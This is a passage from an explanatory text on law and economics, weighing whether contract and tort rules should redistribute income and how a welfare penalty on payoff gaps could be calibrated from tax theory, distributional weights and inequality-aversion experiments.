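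Hitzig and Niswonger's regulator avoids this last problem by setting a default contract, which affects pay as well as benefits. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that contract rules may redistribute when the state also regulates the price, but they point out that the price regulation could redistribute instead.

### What the argument assumes

The argument doesn't require the existing income tax to be the best one possible. But it does depend on several other assumptions:

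- The government adjusts taxes to offset the effects of legal rules on the distribution of income.
- People respond to a dollar lost through a legal rule as they would to a dollar lost in tax.
- People differ in how much they can earn, but not in other ways that affect how a rule treats them.
- The regulated activity doesn't change how much people want to work.

Kaplow and Shavell illustrate the last assumption with yachts. Yachting takes a lot of time, so a rule that makes it more expensive also makes leisure less attractive to the rich. They may then work more, which partly offsets the income tax's disincentive to work. Private jets save time, so the same reasoning might justify a rule that favors their owners. The best adjustment therefore depends on how an activity affects work and can favor either the rich or the poor. Kaplow and Shavell add that taxing the activity would usually work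 better than changing the legal rule.

*When Should the Legal System Help Redistribute Income?* (Goldin and Liscow 2026) lists further conditions under which legal rules should depart from efficiency, such as tax evasion and regulated activities that generate income. The second condition could matter for labor contracts, because most people earn their income from a job. But it doesn't establish that the departure should favor workers.

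### Differences that an income tax misses

Sanchirico (1997), in *Taxes Versus Legal Rules as Instruments for Equity*, agrees that courts shouldn't charge rich people higher damages for the same accident, but denies that damages should therefore equal the harm, which is the efficient level. In Sanchirico's model, people differ in how easily they can avoid accidents as well as in how much they can earn.

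Near the efficient level, a small change in damages has almost no effect on total surplus, because surplus peaks there. But higher damages transfer money from accident-prone people to careful ones. A planner with any concern for inequality should therefore set damages above the harm if accident-prone people tend to be better off, and below it if they tend to be worse off.

Sanchirico's planner uses a function closely related to W. Each person's utility v contributes bv − (a/2)v² to social welfare, where a and b are constants. For two people, the contributions add up to

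bS − (a/4)(S² + D²)

At any given total surplus, this function ranks outcomes as S − βD² does. But the planner never favors levelling down, because Sanchirico considers only utility levels at which an increase in anyone's utility still raises social welfare.

In a numerical example where productive people tend to be accident-prone, the best damages are about 145% of the harm. This apparently large departure from efficiency barely reduces inequality. The standard deviation of utility falls only from 5,622 to 5,620, because nearly all the inequality in the example comes from work. Sanchirico says the example is not an estimate for a real economy.

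Kaplow and Shavell reply with an example in which everyone is equally rich and owns a yacht, but some people are clumsy. The clumsy owners cause more accidents, spill champagne on their rugs and back their cars into lampposts. Since they are worse off, Sanchirico's reasoning calls for lower damages to help them. Kaplow and Shavell accept the logic but say it has little to do with helping the poor, and they doubt it matters in practice.

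It may matter more for health benefits. A worker with a chronic illness and a healthy one can have the same salary, so a tax based only on income treats them alike. Default benefits affect them differently, and Hitzig and Niswonger's regulator uses this difference to reduce the variation in the gap. In an earlier article, Liscow argues more generally that legal rules should sometimes consider characteristics other than income if the tax system handles them poorly. A defender of the tax argument could answer that public health insurance reaches sick people more directly, including those without a job.

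### Costs that people underestimate

Jolls (1998), in *Behavioral Economics Analysis of Redistributive Legal Rules*, questions whether legal rules discourage work as much as taxes do. Suppose a high earner has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident, and a redistributive rule adds $500,000 to the damages. The expected cost equals that of a $10,000 tax. But people tend to underestimate their own risk of accidents and lawsuits. In studies that Jolls cites, people put their own risk of various misfortunes 20% to 80% below the average person's.

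If the high earner thinks the chance of an accident is 1%, the rule seems to cost only $5,000. The rule then discourages work less than the tax does, even though it moves just as much money. People may also think of damages as separate from their pay, so even a risk they estimate correctly has less effect on how much they work.

Jolls acknowledges that only direct evidence could settle the matter and that none was available at the time. Insurance also weakens the effect because it replaces much of an uncertain loss with a regular premium. Even if Jolls is right about work, an inefficient rule distorts the activity it regulates, so the benefit of its smaller effect on work has to outweigh that loss.

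The argument is about accidents between strangers, and Jolls explicitly leaves contracts aside. The argument is less convincing for required health benefits, because employers pay for them regularly and can see what they cost. Jolls also notes that competition may drive out firms that misjudge such costs.

### When taxes don't compensate the poor

In Kaplow and Shavell's example, the government raises taxes on the rich and payments to the poor when it adopts the efficient rule. Liscow (2022), in *Redistribution For Realists*, argues that the United States can't rely on such adjustments. Many Americans regard their pre-tax income as rightfully theirs and resist heavy redistribution through taxes, but they may support redistribution in the form of food, housing or transport. Liscow calls these separate attitudes "policy silos", and estimates that the tax code redistributes about one-ninth as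 much as it should if all redistribution has to happen through taxes.

*Is Efficiency Biased?* (Liscow 2018) argues that many efficient policies systematically give more to the rich. The missing compensation therefore matters more than it might if these policies helped rich and poor equally on average. Liscow proposes redistributing modestly in many areas of law, since the first small departure from an efficient rule usually reduces efficiency least. For a planner who uses W, this would mean a small positive β in many laws instead of a large β in one.

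Weisbach (2024), in *Redistribution with Political Constraints*, defends the tax argument on the grounds that taxes don't have to respond to each new law separately, because only the combined effect of all changes matters. American taxes and transfers have become markedly more progressive over several decades. Weisbach thinks this strongly suggests that the system adjusts enough, but accepts that the data can't prove it.

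Weisbach also argues that contract law would be a poor substitute even if taxes failed to adjust. Once lawmakers accept redistribution through legal rules, they can use those rules to favor the rich as well as the poor, so successive governments may undo each other's work. Suppose one government adopts a rule that moves $10 million to workers and wastes $2 million. The next adds a rule that moves $9 million back and wastes another $2 million. Together, the two rules waste $4 million and leave workers only $1 million ahead.

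W offers some protection because its penalty shrinks only when the gap narrows, whichever party is ahead. But a government that wanted to favor firms could still choose an uneven target, or measure utility in a way that makes workers look better off than they are.

Public opinion gives some support to Liscow's pessimism about taxes. Grimalda, Brunetti and colleagues (2025) report in *What do people value in equality?* that demand for redistribution has stagnated, even among people with the lowest incomes, despite growing inequality within countries. Voters who don't want more redistribution through taxes may not want it through contract law either, and Liscow's case depends on their treating the two differently.

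### Unequal bargains and poor people

The gap between two parties' gains from a contract may be a weak indicator of who is poor. Suppose a consultant who earns $300,000 a year signs a contract with a café owner who earns $30,000. The consultant gains $1,000 and the café owner gains $3,000. If the planner compares only these gains, the café owner is ahead by $2,000, so the penalty is a reason to move money to the consultant. A regulator who wants to help the poor should therefore not use this gap as a guide.

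A regulator who wants to fairly divide what two people create together has a different reason for a positive β. Kaplow and Shavell limit their 1994 argument to the overall distribution of income or wealth and set aside what people deserve to be paid. Suppose two workers earn the same salary, but one creates far more value and so gets a much smaller share of it. An income tax treats them alike, so it can't correct the difference in shares.

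The case for β = 0 is therefore strongest when the penalty is meant only to reduce inequality across society and taxes can do that well. It is weaker when taxes miss an important difference between people, and it doesn't directly address fairness within a contract. The regulator can't derive a specific value of β from these considerations.

### Distributional weights in government

Governments have sometimes put numbers on a similar concern in cost-benefit analysis, which adds up the gains and losses from a policy in money. An unweighted analysis counts a dollar equally whoever receives it. A distributional weight makes a dollar count for more if it goes to someone with a low income. A common formula is

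weight = (median income / person's income)^η

where η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. The UK Treasury's *Green Book*, the British government's guide to appraising policies, used an η of 1.3 in its 2022 edition. In 2023, the American budget office revised Circular A-4, its guide to analyzing regulations, to let agencies use such weights, and it suggested an η of 1.4. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the office to withdraw that version and restore the one from 2003, which had no such weights.

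| Person's income | Weight at η = 1.3 | Weight at η = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the median | 2.46 | 2.64 |
| The median | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the median | 0.41 | 0.38 |

Arnold Harberger objected in 1978 that such weights can justify very wasteful projects. With η = 1.3, an analyst would approve a project that takes $1 from someone with twice the median income and gives 17 cents to someone with half the median, wasting the other 83 cents.

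One reply is that the weights show how much the money matters to each person, but the analyst should still reject the project if there is a cheaper way to help. Hendren estimates that the tax system can move $1 of surplus to the poor at a cost of roughly $1.50 to $2 to the rich. If so, a project that costs the rich almost $6 for each dollar the poor receive is a bad choice, however much society values equality. Kaplow and Shavell note that Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser made essentially this tax argument about distributional weights in 1979.

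Leaving out weights also has distributional effects. Liscow describes American transport guidance that valued an hour saved at $25 for relatively poor people on buses and $63 for richer people at airports, because the air travelers earn more. Suppose the two groups' incomes are in the same ratio as these values. If the air passenger's hour is still counted as $63, the bus passenger's would count as $83 with η = 1.3. With η = 1, the two hours would count equally.

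Distributional weights can't tell a planner what β should be, because they depend on each person's own income and not on the gap between two people. Suppose a worker has half the median income and an employer has the median income. At η = 1.3, a dollar for the worker counts 2.46 times as much as a dollar for the employer. In W, the corresponding ratio is

(1 + 2βD)/(1 − 2βD)

This equals 2.46 when βD is about 0.21. If the employer gains $100 more than the worker from their contract, β has to be 0.0021 per dollar. If the employer gains $10,000 more, β has to be a hundred times smaller, even though the parties' incomes, and therefore their distributional weights, are the same in both cases.

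### What people choose when their own money is at stake

Experiments can measure how much money people will give up to avoid an unequal outcome. In *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2025) conclude from many studies that a large majority of people care about more than their own payoff.

The most influential model is by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who published it in 1999. For two people, it can be written as

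satisfaction = own payoff − e × amount behind − g × amount ahead

Here e measures how much people dislike having less than the other person, sometimes called envy, and g measures how much they dislike having more, sometimes called guilt. Like S − b|D|, the model penalizes the gap in proportion to its size. Fehr and Schmidt assume that g is below 1, because otherwise someone who is ahead would throw away money just to reduce their lead. W has no such limit, which is why it can favor levelling down.

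*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combines 289 estimates of e and g from 40 articles. The average e is 0.467, with a 95% probability that the true value is between 0.302 and 0.642. The average g is 0.331, with a corresponding range of 0.266 to 0.396.

We can use these averages to predict behavior. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. With $10 to divide, a person with e = 0.467 rejects any offer below about $2.40. Someone who is ahead and has g = 0.331 will give up $1 if the other person gets a little over $2, but not if the other person gets only $1.

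The estimates vary widely around these averages. About 40% of the estimates of e are zero or negative, which means they show no dislike of being behind. Being behind matters more than being ahead in only 57 of the 140 pairs of estimates, although Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind it at least as much. Nunnari and Pozzi also find that estimates of e are higher in games where players respond to each other than in tasks where only one person chooses, while estimates of g are lower. They find no compelling evidence that selective publication explains the overall results.

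The penalty in Bolton and Ockenfels's model depends on a person's share of the total. In their two-person example, it is proportional to the squared difference between that share and one-half. The better-off person's share exceeds one-half by D/(2S), so the penalty is proportional to D²/S². Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves this penalty unchanged but multiplies the penalty in W by 100.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* also provides evidence on the shape of the penalty. Participants chose between two pairs of payoffs for themselves and another person. Their sensitivity to inequality grew more than proportionally with the gap, which gives some support to a curved penalty. They also minded being ahead more than being behind. But every payoff was between 1 and 5, so the study provides little evidence about large gaps.

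Choices that seem to reflect a dislike of inequality may come from concern for the worst-off person. With two people, these motives are hard to separate, because at any fixed total, raising the lower payoff also narrows the gap. Adding a third person makes this easier. For example, someone who cares about the total and the worst-off person would prefer payoffs of (12, 6, 4) to (8, 6, 4), while someone who dislikes gaps enough would prefer the second.

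In a 2004 study of similar three-person choices, Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel found that concern for the total and for the worst-off person explained many choices that others had attributed to a dislike of inequality. For a planner, this evidence favors a rule that combines total surplus with the lowest utility over one that penalizes every gap.

### Personal dislike and impartial judgment

Someone who rejects $2 out of $10 in an ultimatum game may be angry about a stingy offer, so the rejection doesn't show what that person would want a regulator to do for two strangers. A planner using W would prefer (0, 0) to (8, 2) only if β exceeded 10/36, about 0.28. Many people who reject such an offer would probably be appalled if a regulator destroyed the whole $10 on someone else's behalf.

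A planner who wants to respect people's own dislike of inequality can include it in u1 and u2. Under Fehr and Schmidt's model, if party 1 is ahead by D in money, party 1's satisfaction is their payoff minus gD, and party 2's is their payoff minus eD. Adding the two gives

total payoff − (e + g)D

With Nunnari and Pozzi's averages, e + g is about 0.8, so a planner who only adds up satisfaction already subtracts 80 cents for each dollar of the gap. If the planner then bases β on the same experiments, the parties' dislike of inequality counts twice. β should include only what is wrong with the gap beyond how the parties feel about it. The planner may also want to leave out envy entirely, as with the pedestrian who enjoys the motorcyclist's accident.

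Researchers can get closer to an impartial judgment by asking "spectators", who have no money at stake, to divide earnings between two other people. In a 2020 study of the United States and Norway, Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden asked large, nationally representative samples to do this for pairs of real workers. Some spectators learned that luck had decided which worker would earn $6 and which would earn nothing, and others learned that the more productive worker had earned the money. In a third version, luck again decided the earnings, but each dollar given to the worker with nothing cost the other worker two dollars.

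Spectators in both countries accepted more inequality when it reflected productivity than when it reflected luck, and Americans accepted more than Norwegians did. The source of the inequality influenced spectators' choices much more than the cost of redistribution did. Almås, Cappelen, Tungodden and Erik Sørensen later ran a similar study with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. They again found that the source of inequality mattered considerably more than the cost of reducing it, although views of fairness differed between countries.

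### From a choice to a number

If someone is indifferent between two outcomes, W gives both the same score, and with outsiders unaffected it follows that

β = (difference in total surplus)/(difference in squared gaps)

For (10, 2) and (5, 5), this gives the 1/32 found earlier. A researcher can get a more precise answer by asking which equal outcome, (x, x), someone considers exactly as good as (10, 2). The implied β is (12 − 2x)/64.

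| Equal amount, x | Implied β | Gap above which W favors levelling down |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 1/64 | 32 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 16 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 8 |
| 3 | 3/32 | 5.33 |

The researcher can use the last column to check whether W describes someone's views. A person who answers 3 should also prefer (9, 2) to (10, 2), since W is 6.41 for the first and 6 for the second. If the person doesn't, no value of β fits both answers.

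Most experiments offer only a few options, so a choice gives a range for β. When each dollar for the poorer worker costs the richer one two, spectators who deal in whole dollars can choose from four outcomes:

| Outcome | Score under W | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 6 − 36β | β is below 1/27 |
| (4, 1) | 5 − 9β | β is between 1/27 and 1/9 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | β is above 1/9 |
| (0, 3) | 3 − 9β | Never |

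Suppose a spectator picks (2, 2) when luck decided the earnings, but would pick (6, 0) at the same cost if the richer worker had earned the money. The first choice implies a β above 1/9 and the second a β below 1/27. The two choices can be consistent because the reason for the gap has changed, but W uses only the utilities, so no single β fits both.

### Why the number doesn't transfer

A β from an experiment with $10 at stake can give absurd results in a labor contract. At β = 1/32 per dollar, a $10,000 gap carries a penalty of about $3.1 million. Changing the unit of measurement and adjusting β to match doesn't help, because the gap is still a thousand times larger than a $10 gap.

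The regulator could divide β by 1,000 because the stakes are 1,000 times larger. Then W would rank ($10,000, $2,000) against ($5,000, $5,000) as it ranks (10, 2) against (5, 5). But this adjustment assumes that people care about shares of the total rather than absolute gaps, as in Bolton and Ockenfels's model. If they do, β has to change with every contract to represent their views.

It would be better to ask people about contracts with realistic stakes and to tell them what each party contributed and what each would have without the contract. Even then, the answers would apply only to similar contracts. Spectators might accept a gap between a firm and a well-paid engineer but object to the same gap between a firm and a delivery worker who has no other offers. They might also view health benefits differently from cash.

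### Why measured preferences don't settle the matter

Even a perfect survey would measure only what people think β should be. Those views may rest on false beliefs, for example about how much of someone's income comes from luck, or on favoritism toward some groups. If most spectators accepted a wide gap only when the poorer worker was an immigrant, this would be evidence of prejudice, but it wouldn't show that immigrants have a weaker claim to a fair share.

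Measured preferences still matter in a democracy, because a regulator shouldn't just impose its own idea of fairness on everyone. Surveys can show which values of β have wide support and whether people change their minds when they learn what those values imply. For instance, most people might choose (4, 4) over (10, 2) until they learn that this commits them to a β above 1/16, at which W also ranks (9.9, 2) above (10, 2). They would then have to decide which of the two judgments to give up, or whether to reject W.
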